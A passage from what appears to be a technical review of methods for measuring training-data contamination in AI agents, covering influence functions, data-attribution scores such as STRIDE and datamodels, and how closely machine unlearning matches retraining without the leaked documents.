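Neither Ruis nor Grosse could score a whole training set. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could instead rely on rare documents for reasoning, and that their sample missed them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and simple subtraction is not a rare topic.

That reply is convincing for subtraction but would not work for a Kaggle contest, where the winning solution may exist in only a few places. Suppose the training data contain 10 trillion tokens and 20 copies of the winner's notebook. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens includes one document in 4,000, so the chance that it contains any of the copies is about 0.5%. Ranking the documents in such a sample can show which kinds of document matter collectively, but it can't show that the agent didn't depend on the notebook.

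For contamination, it makes more sense to choose the documents first. An evaluator who has a list of the contest's notebooks and discussion posts can calculate gradients for only those documents, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to scan the training data. The same calculation for notebooks from similar contests would provide a baseline.

The scores might still miss some relevant posts. Grosse and colleagues found that a document had almost no influence if phrases related to the output came before phrases related to the prompt. So a post that describes pseudo-labelling first and names the contest only at the end might get a low score when an agent is given the contest and responds with pseudo-labelling.

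### A change near the trained model

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for the mean of three numbers, but a neural network has many settings that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep, wide ones. Their quality also depended on factors such as the strength of weight decay and the choice of test image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues revisited these experiments and examined whether the procedures for checking the estimates were sound.

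A more influential reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources, three of which accounted for most of it:

- **Starting point:** retraining begins with random parameters, while the estimate describes a small change to a model that has already finished training.
- **Damping:** the constant that prevents division by zero also keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters.
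- **Unfinished training:** if the original training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.

The straight-line assumption, which caused the error in the example with three numbers, mattered much less. So did the approximate inversion of the Hessian.

Bae and colleagues then described what the estimate does approximate, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It starts with the trained model and looks for nearby parameters that minimise

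change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss on x + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained parameters

where λ is the damping constant. The middle term makes the model worse at predicting x, and the other two penalise any other change. This is closer to machine unlearning, in which researchers alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, than to training a new one.

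They tested the idea by deleting single images from a set of handwritten digits and predicting the change in loss on a test image. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of three procedures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model without the image | Local response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
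| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates closely match the local response but barely match the results of retraining. The researchers deleted only 20 images per network, so chance could easily produce correlations of 0.4 or -0.4, and most of the figures for retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. Removing one image from thousands also changes a network so little that ordinary variation between training runs may hide the effect.

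Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining without an example, which is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But the difference is crucial for contamination, because the definition concerns a model trained without the documents. The validation of EK-FAC has the same limitation. Grosse and colleagues checked it against the local response because retraining required too much compute, and they left open how well that response matches the effects of real training.

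### Groups of documents and redundant copies

A removal set usually contains many documents, and the simplest way to estimate their combined effect is to add up their individual estimates. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) develops an estimate for whole groups, but it also measures accuracy against the local response.

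Adding up separate estimates also fails for redundant documents. In the earlier example, either notebook A or notebook B is enough for the medal, so giving one of them slightly less weight leaves the medal rate unchanged. The estimates for both notebooks, and their sum, are therefore close to zero, even though removing both would lower the medal rate by 80 points.

Despite these problems, a ranking can still pick out documents that matter when someone retrains. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension test whose questions often involve arithmetic. They then removed some of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each condition:

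| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by simple gradient comparison | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing the 2,000 examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered accuracy by 19 points more than removing 2,000 at random. Choosing examples by comparing gradients and ignoring the Hessian, which needs less compute, produced most of that extra loss. The result is encouraging because it measures correct answers and not just probabilities. However, the examples came from fine-tuning, and the researchers could not afford a similar test with pretraining data.

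Other results with language models conflict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They suggest, as one explanation, that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that attribution methods found the sources of facts better than text search did. Comparing the methods' document rankings with results from models retrained on many subsets of the training data would test the methods more directly.

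### Long agent runs

The formula requires an output f that changes smoothly with the parameters. The log-probability of a short answer does, but whether an agent wins a Kaggle medal does not, because that depends on thousands of lines of code, the results of running them and how the agent reacts to those results.

If f were the log-probability of everything the agent wrote during a successful run, routine code would dominate the score, because it makes up most of that text. Suppose a winner's post adds 2 to the log-probability of the sentence in which the agent decides to use pseudo-labelling, and affects nothing else. A Python manual that adds only 0.0001 to the log-probability of each of 100,000 tokens scores 10, so it ranks well above the post.

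Scoring only the decisive sentence would avoid this, but someone has to identify that sentence. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour is harder to trace to its cause within a run when other steps come between the two. In a day-long run, the decision that won the medal may come hundreds of steps before the final submission.

Research on robots offers a better choice of f. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each human demonstration in a robot's training data affects the robot's average performance over complete attempts at a task. The equivalent for an agent is the medal rate, whose slope can be estimated from many runs without knowing which step was decisive. For a small change in a document's weight,

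change in medal rate ≈ p × (1 − p) × (average score in successful runs − average score in failed runs)

where p is the medal rate and the score is the estimated change in the log-probability of everything the agent wrote in that run. For example, let the agent win in 60% of runs, and let an extra copy of a post raise the log-probability of successful runs by 0.10 on average and that of failed runs by 0.02. The estimated gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.08, or about 1.9 percentage points. A Python manual that helps successful and failed runs equally now gets a score of zero, as it should if slightly more Python would not change the medal rate.

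Each run's score is noisy because it adds up small effects over a very long text, so it could take hundreds of runs to detect a difference of 0.08, and each run can last a day. The gradients are also harder to store. Grosse and colleagues could compress theirs because a short text produces a gradient with a simple structure, but the gradient from a text of 100,000 tokens may not compress nearly as well.

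An agent's later training complicates these estimates further. Ruis and colleagues used models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but scored only pretraining documents and assumed that fine-tuning did not alter the curvature. Many agents also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that changing one training example then changes the model's later attempts, and so the data it learns from next. For example, a winner's notebook might make an agent slightly more likely to try pseudo-labelling early in reinforcement learning. If those attempts earned rewards, the agent would try it more often, and much of the notebook's effect would come through training data that would not have existed without it. An influence function that treats the training data as fixed omits this indirect effect.

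*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested gradient-based attribution in this kind of training and found that the size of a step's gradient could distort the scores. It also recommends repeating the analysis with several training runs and several sets of generated attempts, because the results vary between them. For an agent that works on one ML task for a day, each repetition would require another round of reinforcement learning and another large set of day-long runs, so influence functions would lose much of their computational advantage.

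## Testing attribution methods on leaks that were planted

Researchers can check an attribution method by training new models on many random parts of the data and comparing the results with the method's predictions. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a measure called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test item, such as a mathematics problem, the procedure is:

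1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output on the item (for example, its loss).
2. Use the attribution method to give every training document a score for that item. Predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the documents in its subset.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A value of 1 means that the method put the models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the real one.

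The LDS is the average over many test items. Unlike the local response that researchers usually use to check influence functions, it uses models trained without some of the documents. Training 256 such models on 30% of the data each takes about as much compute as 77 full training runs.

### Fitting the scores to retrained models

The most direct way to get a high LDS is to choose the scores that best fit the retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this in *Datamodels* (2022) for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they then used regression to give every training image a weight, so that the sum of the weights in a subset predicted how confidently a classifier trained on that subset would choose the right category. They call the fitted formula a datamodel.

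On new random halves, the correlation between predictions and results was above 0.99. (This was an ordinary correlation, and the researchers averaged each result over 100 classifiers to reduce chance variation.)

They also used datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make classifiers misclassify a test image on average. They used the datamodels' weights to choose which images to remove, then retrained to check whether the removal worked. For a fifth of the 300 test images they studied, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough. An evaluator could look for removal sets for a contaminated benchmark the same way, using attribution scores to choose candidate documents and retraining to test them.

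The classifiers took 17 seconds each to train, so a machine with eight graphics processors trained 300,000 of them in about a week, but nobody can train that many large language models.

### How STRIDE avoids retraining

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace the retrained models with small adjustments to a single finished model. They divide the training text into many overlapping subsets. For each subset, they learn a small change to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Three requirements shape these changes:

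- The adjusted model should predict the texts in the subset better.
- Its predictions on other texts should stay about the same.
- The effects of the different changes should be close to what adding up one score per document would give.

To trace a prediction, the researchers apply each change in turn and measure how much the loss on the test text falls. This gives them one measurement per subset, but they need a score for every document. In their largest setting, they have 1,000 measurements from which to score about 11.4 million pieces of text.

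This can work if only about 50 documents matter, much as a laboratory can find a few infected people by testing mixed blood samples, but it would be hopeless if every document mattered a little. STRIDE uses sparse regression, which looks for a solution in which most scores are exactly zero. In the pretraining experiments, it typically left 53 to 56 pieces of text with a non-zero score. It therefore can't easily represent an output that depends slightly on thousands of documents, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that many outputs do.

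Dagli and colleagues describe the changes as mimicking models retrained on subsets, but they learn the changes without using any retrained models. The first requirement resembles training the model further on a subset, whereas contamination concerns a model that was never trained on it. Only the LDS can show whether further training is a good stand-in for leaving the subset out.

They trained four language models on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens and calculated the LDS with 256 subsets and 500 test texts. They compared STRIDE mainly with LoGRA, which estimates influence functions from compressed gradients, and AirRep, which trains a small text-comparison model to predict the effects of training data. The table also includes GTE, an ordinary tool that compares the meaning of texts without using the language model.

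| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible | 116.1 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size and needed less than a tenth of AirRep's time, though the times for AirRep and LoGRA are estimates from partial runs. On fine-tuned models, STRIDE and AirRep were closer, with STRIDE ahead on two datasets and AirRep on the other two.

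### How strong is a correlation of 0.17?

STRIDE predicts the loss only weakly. Another statistic in the same experiment, Kendall's τ, was 0.128 for the largest model, which means that STRIDE correctly predicts which of two random subsets gives the higher loss about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GTE only compares texts, yet its 0.128 is not far behind STRIDE's 0.167.

Part of the shortfall may come from randomness in training, which no attribution method can predict. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this randomness by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. They then calculated, through every step of training, how the final loss would change if a given example counted slightly more or less. When they dropped a random 1% of the examples, their predictions had a rank correlation with the true losses of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97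 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods had a correlation of 0.25 on the classifier and were no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

These figures aren't directly comparable with STRIDE's, which come from pretraining and from subsets that leave out most of the data, but they show that much better predictions are possible in some settings. But according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation takes about as much compute as the training run itself, and each test item needs its own. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run, so estimating an average removal effect would mean repeating the calculation over several runs.

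### Leaking MATH problems on purpose

Dagli and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods could find leaks they had planted. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about 22,600 pieces of text, mostly ordinary web pages. In the contaminated versions, they replaced some pages with 100 copies each of 22, 45 or 68 problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained three models for each number of problems, and one clean model on web text alone.

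This was a huge dose. The copies made up about 10% of the training examples at the lowest level and 30% at the highest.

| Model | Accuracy on leaked problems | Accuracy on 500 other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | – | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on web text only | – | 2.4% |
| 22 problems leaked | 81.8% | 11.2% |
| 45 problems leaked | 85.9% | 11.5% |
| 68 problems leaked | 89.7% | 9.7% |

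The researchers compare the contaminated models with the original one. Accuracy on the other problems hardly changed, so they conclude that the leak made the models memorize particular problems without broadly improving their mathematical ability.

The removal effect should instead be measured against the clean model that had the same kind of fine-tuning. If that model would also have solved about 2.4% of the leaked problems, removing the leak lowers accuracy on them by 79 to 87 points. It also lowers accuracy on the other problems by 7 to 9 points. Fine-tuning on web pages apparently damaged the model's mathematical ability, and the leaked solutions prevented most of the damage. The effect on the leaked problems is still about ten times larger, so most of it was specific to them.

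### Finding the leaked copy

For each leaked problem, the researchers then checked whether an attribution method found its copy in the training data. With LoGRA and STRIDE, they counted a copy as found if its score was among the 100 highest or 100 lowest. With AirRep, its score had to be among the 10 highest.

| Method | Leaked copies found | Contaminated models tested |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 91.9% | 9 |
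| LoGRA | 62.1% | 9 |
| STRIDE | 32.6% | 7 |
| LoGRA or STRIDE | 74.2% | 7 |

LoGRA would have found about 1.1% by chance and STRIDE 0.4%, so all the methods did far better than guessing. But counting the lowest scores makes the middle two rows look better than they are, because a very low score, taken literally, means that training on the copy made the model worse at the problem. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGRA gave 15 of the copies very high scores and 12 very low ones, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have found a third of the leaks.

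STRIDE's lowest possible score is zero, which means no influence. Some copies counted as found because STRIDE gave them a score of zero.

Dagli and colleagues used a ready-made version of AirRep that they had not fitted to the contaminated models, so its rankings couldn't depend on what those models had learned. It found 89.8% of the copies of problems the model had memorized and 94.2% of the copies of problems it had not memorized. AirRep was matching text, as they point out, and they treat it as a test for duplicates.

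A method can therefore find nearly every leaked document without measuring whether the model's success depends on those documents. Even a method that examines the model could retrieve a copy of an easy problem that the model would have solved anyway. That would rarely happen in this experiment, because the model could solve few MATH problems without the leak.

A harder test would leak equal numbers of problems that the clean model already solves and problems that it doesn't. A method that measures dependence should give high scores only to the second kind. Researchers could also use the scores to predict how far accuracy on each problem would fall without the leak, then check the predictions by retraining models without it.

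### When effects don't add up

The LDS itself adds up scores, and STRIDE also trains its adjustments to be additive. Without that requirement, its LDS for the largest model fell from 0.167 to 0.092. The researchers warn that additivity may fail for some kinds of memorization, which is a serious limitation for a tool meant to detect contamination.

Redundant documents show what goes wrong. Take the two notebooks that are each enough for a medal, and fit the best additive scores to models trained on random halves of the data:

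| Notebooks in the training data | Actual medal rate | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% |
| A only | 90% | 70% |
| B only | 90% | 70% |
| Both | 90% | 110% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.82, which would be an excellent LDS. But the predicted fall from removing one notebook from the full data is 40 points, when the true effect is zero. The predicted fall from removing both is 80 points, which happens to be right. With five such notebooks, each gets a score of 5 points, so the predicted fall from removing all five is 25 points, when the true fall is still 80.

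Additive estimates can be more accurate than this on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them on logistic regression models, which are quick to retrain. On each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups of examples, one at a time. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and many consisted of similar examples. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small.

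Their analysis of identical copies explains when the error is large. For m copies of one example,

actual effect ≈ estimated effect / (1 − m × c)

where c measures how much of what holds the model's prediction on that example in place comes from a single copy. If ten copies supply 90% of it, the actual effect is ten times the estimate. The error is therefore worst when little else in the data teaches the same thing, as with a trick that appears only in the write-ups of one contest. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, and left open whether their encouraging results would hold for neural networks.

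*Datamodels* predicted the effects of removing training images from neural-network image classifiers, and its predictions were mostly accurate. Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, including those most similar to the test image. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. However, these predictions required hundreds of thousands of retrained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyses an approximation that takes less compute. It finds that treating the model as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, at least when there are fewer parameters than training examples.

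The high correlations for language models come from experiments that remove random examples, which hardly test redundancy. If an experimenter drops a random 1% of the data, the chance that five particular notebooks all disappear is one in ten billion. A method could predict the results of these experiments almost perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of removing all five notebooks, which is what matters for contamination.

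One remedy is to group the documents before drawing the subsets, so that each subset contains either all five notebooks or none of them. The group then has a single score, and fitting that score to retrained models gives the correct 80 points. As with retraining, the evaluator still has to decide which documents belong in the group.

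## How closely unlearning matches retraining

Attribution scores can help an evaluator choose a removal set, but testing how an agent would do in Kaggle contests without those documents also requires a model. Machine unlearning produces one by altering the finished model instead of retraining from scratch. An evaluator could run the same agent on the original and altered models and use the difference in medal rates to estimate the removal effect. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the altered model matches one retrained without the removal set.

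Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call unlearning exact if the altered models have the same distribution as models retrained without the documents. They compare distributions because two retrainings on the same data produce different models. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For any possible outcome,

P(outcome with the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the retrained model) + δ

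and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if an agent using the retrained model wins a medal in 20% of attempts, one using the unlearned model must win in between 18.1% and 22.1%. The methods that guarantee this for neural networks tend to lower accuracy considerably or require changes to the original training, so researchers usually have to test how close they have come.

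### How the methods work

Training lowers a model's loss on each document, so the most direct way to undo it is to raise the loss again. This is gradient ascent. On its own it can ruin the model, so researchers usually add a second term that preserves performance on the rest of the data:

quantity to minimise = −(loss on the removal set) + (loss on a sample of the remaining data)

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the unwanted text less probable, but limits how far the model can move from its original predictions. Other methods train the model to give different answers, such as "I do not know the answer". *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tests one that uses random answers. Methods such as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) change the model's internal representations. RMU alters a few neighbouring layers so that they no longer process the unwanted material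 normally.

None of these methods provides a way to tell in advance what the retrained model would do. Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss on a notebook long after it has passed the retrained model's loss, and the right stopping point differs from one document to the next. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Training a model to refuse also fails to match retraining, because a model that refused would score zero in the contest, while a model retrained without the winner's notebook would still enter and might win.

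### Two errors with opposite effects

The estimate from unlearning differs from the true removal effect as follows:

estimated effect = removal effect + (retrained model's success rate − unlearned model's success rate)

If some recall remains, the unlearned model succeeds too often and the estimate is too small, which hides contamination. If unlearning damages other abilities, the model succeeds too rarely and the estimate is too large, which imitates contamination. The table uses invented medal rates:

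| Model | Target contest | Sibling contests | Estimated effect in the target contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | – |
| Retrained without the documents | 35% | 58% | 25 points (correct) |
| Unlearned, some recall left | 50% | 59% | 10 points |
| Unlearned, other abilities damaged | 15% | 38% | 45 points |
| Unlearned, both errors | 35% | 45% | 25 points (by accident) |

In the fourth row, the medal rate falls by 45 points in the target contest and 22 in its siblings. Subtracting the sibling drop to correct for damage from unlearning leaves 23 points, the same as for the retrained model (25 − 2). This correction assumes that unlearning damages performance equally in both groups, and it can't detect leftover recall.

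### Early comparisons with a retrained model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented facts so that the comparison would take less computation. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, then fine-tuned two language models on all of them. The models then had to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference models were the original models fine-tuned again without those authors.

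For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers calculated the ratio of the probabilities of false answers to that of the true one. They then tested statistically whether these ratios had the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models. The p-value is TOFU's measure of "forget quality", and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

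None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. With more authors to forget, some models scored well but became unusable. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running". The damage was also greater for subjects closer to the removal set. In one case, answers about the other imaginary authors became much worse, answers about real authors worsened less, and general knowledge hardly changed. Unlearning one contest could likewise reduce performance on similar contests more than on unrelated tasks.

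Later methods did better on this measure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors with almost no loss of other abilities, while NPO lost 17% of the original model's utility score on average.

However, a high p-value doesn't mean that two models are close. With only 40 questions about two authors, the share of questions below some value of the ratio could differ by about 30 percentage points between the models without the test detecting it. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the test would detect a difference of 10 points. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) also moved the measure to an appendix after finding it too sensitive.

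In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on real news articles and the Harry Potter books, using models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced both word-for-word recall and knowledge of the content, but often weakened other abilities. NPO and task vectors (which subtract the change in weights that the unwanted text produces) removed the most, but both sharply reduced performance on the remaining data. They also worked poorly when the removal set was large or removal requests were repeated.

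In the Harry Potter test, the retained data were pages from a fan encyclopedia about the same books. A model retrained on those pages could still answer some questions about the stories, so unlearning that left a model unable to answer any would have removed too much. A Kaggle contest would raise the same issue if the removal set contained the winning notebook but not the blog posts that describe it.

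### Distances from the retrained model

Yang and Yeung (2026) measure this more directly in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They further trained nine small open models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. For the reference, they repeated the training without the set to be forgotten. They then produced 820 unlearned models with various methods.

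Distance here is KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. On the wordings used in training, gradient ascent and NPO were about 5 to 7 from the reference model. Task vectors, and a method that trains the model to return to its earlier predictions on the unwanted facts, were about 2 to 4 away. On TOFU, the distances were 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO, and about 0.1 for the other two methods.

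Those figures, which put the second pair of methods close to retraining on TOFU, may overstate the match. Yang and Yeung also tested the invented facts in wordings that neither training nor unlearning had used. Models that had seemed close enough to the reference had a loss 2.82 lower on the supposedly forgotten facts than on comparable facts they had never learned, which means they gave the forgotten facts about 17 times the probability expected if they had never learned them.

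Methods that trained on particular sentences mostly suppressed those sentences, and 77% to 87% of the resulting models still retained the facts when they were worded differently. Methods that edited the weights directly removed facts more generally but damaged others they were supposed to preserve. If an evaluator made an agent unlearn the text of a winning notebook, the agent might well stop reciting it but still be able to use its idea in new code.

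Repeating the same training gives different results, which limits how precisely an unlearned model can be compared with a retrained one. When Yang and Yeung repeated the reference training, in nine cases out of ten the loss on individual facts changed by at most 0.93 for a typical model family and 2.92 for the noisiest. After allowing for this variation, they accepted only 38 of the 820 unlearned models as close to the reference, and 29 of those came from the noisiest family, where the tolerance was widest. Only four passed when the strictest tolerance was applied to every family.

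TOFU also showed that a retrained model can partly infer the removed answers from the style of the remaining data. Its loss on the removed authors was between 0.5 and 2, compared with about 8 on other questions it had never seen. Training a model until the removed facts looked completely unfamiliar would therefore far overshoot the retrained model's behavior, which is the correct target.

### When the result depends on the order of training

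Methods that use only the removal set have a further problem. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, making four versions of each model that differed only in the position of the safety data. They then unlearned the safety data with the same procedure each time. Retraining without those data would leave the same three datasets in the same order, so all four versions of a model had the same target.

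Versions of a model that had seen the training data in different orders behaved differently after unlearning. After gradient ascent on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on school mathematics rose by about 6 percentage points if the safety data had come first and fell by about 23 if it had come third. Forgetting was generally slowest when the safety data had come last. Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes the differences between such versions grow exponentially.

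The researchers didn't measure which version came closest to a retrained model, and their argument doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data. But the result means the same unlearning recipe could produce a large removal effect in one agent and a small one in another just because the agents had trained on the same notebooks at different stages.

### Predicting what the retrained model would do

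Georgiev and colleagues propose a method called datamodel matching to supply the missing targets. They first tested how well fine-tuning would work with perfect targets by training an image classifier to reproduce the outputs of a model retrained without the removal set, both on the removed images and on a small sample of the others. The classifier then behaved much like the retrained model on new images too. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of retraining.

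This doesn't yet save anything, because it requires a retrained model. The researchers therefore replaced its outputs with predictions from attribution scores:

target output = original output − sum of the scores of the removed images

The scores came from 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that *Datamodels* also used. With these targets, the unlearned models came close to the retrained ones, and much closer than models produced by earlier methods did.

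The table gives accuracy on new images after removing groups of related photographs from the 50,000 used for training. SCRUB is an earlier method that raises the loss on the removed images while preserving the model's other predictions.

| Images removed | Retrained | Datamodel matching | SCRUB | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.5% | 89.9% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 89.9% | 81.6% | 88.3% |
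| 500 | 88.5% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

Retraining without 500 images hardly changed accuracy, but using gradient ascent to unlearn them reduced it almost to the 10% expected from guessing. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the removed images. Removing more images didn't always do more damage, since SCRUB had its worst result with 100. Datamodel matching was stable, but it was about 1.4 points more accurate than retraining, enough to obscure a small removal effect.

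Datamodel matching uses targets that add up the separate effects of the removed documents, so redundancy can make the targets wrong. If the five notebooks that are each enough for a medal were unlearned this way, the model would be trained towards a medal rate far above that of a model retrained without them. Georgiev and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers with at most 17 categories, and they say that more categories would require much more computation. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

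### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Yang and Yeung showed this by leaving a model's knowledge intact and applying a fixed penalty to the tokens of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the model passed every test that examined only its outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that "machine unlearning" should refer only to attempts to match retraining, because many benchmarks reward a model merely for not disclosing an answer.

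Further training can reveal knowledge that unlearning left in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress knowledge during unlearning, and warns that retraining on part of the removal set can also bring back other parts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a stricter test, fine-tuning the unlearned model on paragraphs about the forgotten subject that don't directly answer the test questions. If accuracy recovers, the paper concludes that unlearning had suppressed the information rather than removed it. For RMU, accuracy recovered fully after two passes over the paragraphs.

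If an unlearned model recovers after a little training on related material, unlearning may have suppressed its knowledge rather than removed it. Testing this requires a control, because a model that had never known the answers might also improve after reading about the subject. Suppose unlearning lowers an agent's medal rate from 60% to 10%, and a little training on general Kaggle material raises it to 50%. If the same training raises a model retrained without the documents from 10% to 15%, most of the unlearned agent's recovery must come from knowledge that unlearning left behind. If the retrained model also reaches 50%, the recovery is not evidence of suppression.

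Suppression can turn into removal if training continues long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning then made some of the grammar's rules improbable. Soon afterwards, the network could relearn most of these rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer fine-tuning, it had lost this advantage. In a contamination test, though, such long training could also change abilities the evaluator wants to preserve.

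Incomplete removal matters particularly for agents because they may write dozens of drafts in a single attempt. A model that seems to have lost the winner's idea when asked once may still reproduce it in one of those drafts, so the evaluator has to test full-length attempts. Researchers who unlearn an algorithm from a model and then ask the model to reinvent it face the same problem.

### Cost compared with retraining

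Basic unlearning takes very little compute. Five passes over a million-token removal set, along with an equal amount of retained text, would use 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 15 trillion in a training run like Llama 3's. An evaluator could try dozens of removal sets with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for one retraining.

Datamodel matching needs much more compute up front. Training 20,000 models on half the data each takes about as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. The researchers found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, but that still amounts to 500 full runs. They leave this compute out of their comparison with retraining because the scores can be reused for many removal requests. They also tried TRAK, an attribution method that needed about a thousandth of the compute, and it still outperformed the earlier unlearning methods. But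 they acknowledge that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much compute as training the original model. For a single removal set, retraining would take about the same amount of compute and give the answer directly.

Checking an unlearning method also requires a retrained model. An evaluator could run the check on a small model, choose the method and settings that best match the effects of retraining without the documents, and apply them to a large model. The settings may not carry over, since Georgiev and colleagues found that most methods were highly sensitive to which training data was removed, even on the same model. The small-scale check would at least estimate the error, which an unlearning experiment on the large model alone can't do.

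## Unlearning an algorithm and asking the model to reinvent it

Researchers can also use unlearning for a more ambitious test, in which they try to remove a whole discovery from a model and see whether the model makes it again. Yang (2025) proposed this test in *Unlearning as Ablation* as a way to find out whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge or only repeat what they trained on. In the counterfactual definition, the removal set is everything about the discovery.

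Yang's procedure starts with a result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm. The experimenter collects its "forget-closure", which contains every statement and paraphrase of T, the lemmas that support it, and the longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. The experimenter makes the model unlearn all of this, then checks for leaks by asking reworded questions, examining the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning it slightly to see whether the knowledge comes back. Finally, the model receives a set of permitted axioms and tools and has to derive T in a form that a program can verify, such as a formal proof or code that passes hidden tests.

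Yang expects even small pilots to be decisive, but the paper is a position paper and reports no experiment.

### Where the closure ends

The forget-closure is hard to define consistently. If the permitted axioms are enough to derive T, they start a chain of reasoning that leads to T, so by Yang's definition they belong in the closure too. But if the experimenter removes them, the model has nothing left to derive T from.

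One of Yang's examples, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm for finding a word in a text, shows the problem. The model is supposed to forget KMP and all the explanations it depends on, then derive the algorithm from first principles, for instance by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the central idea of KMP, so a model that retains it already has most of the answer.

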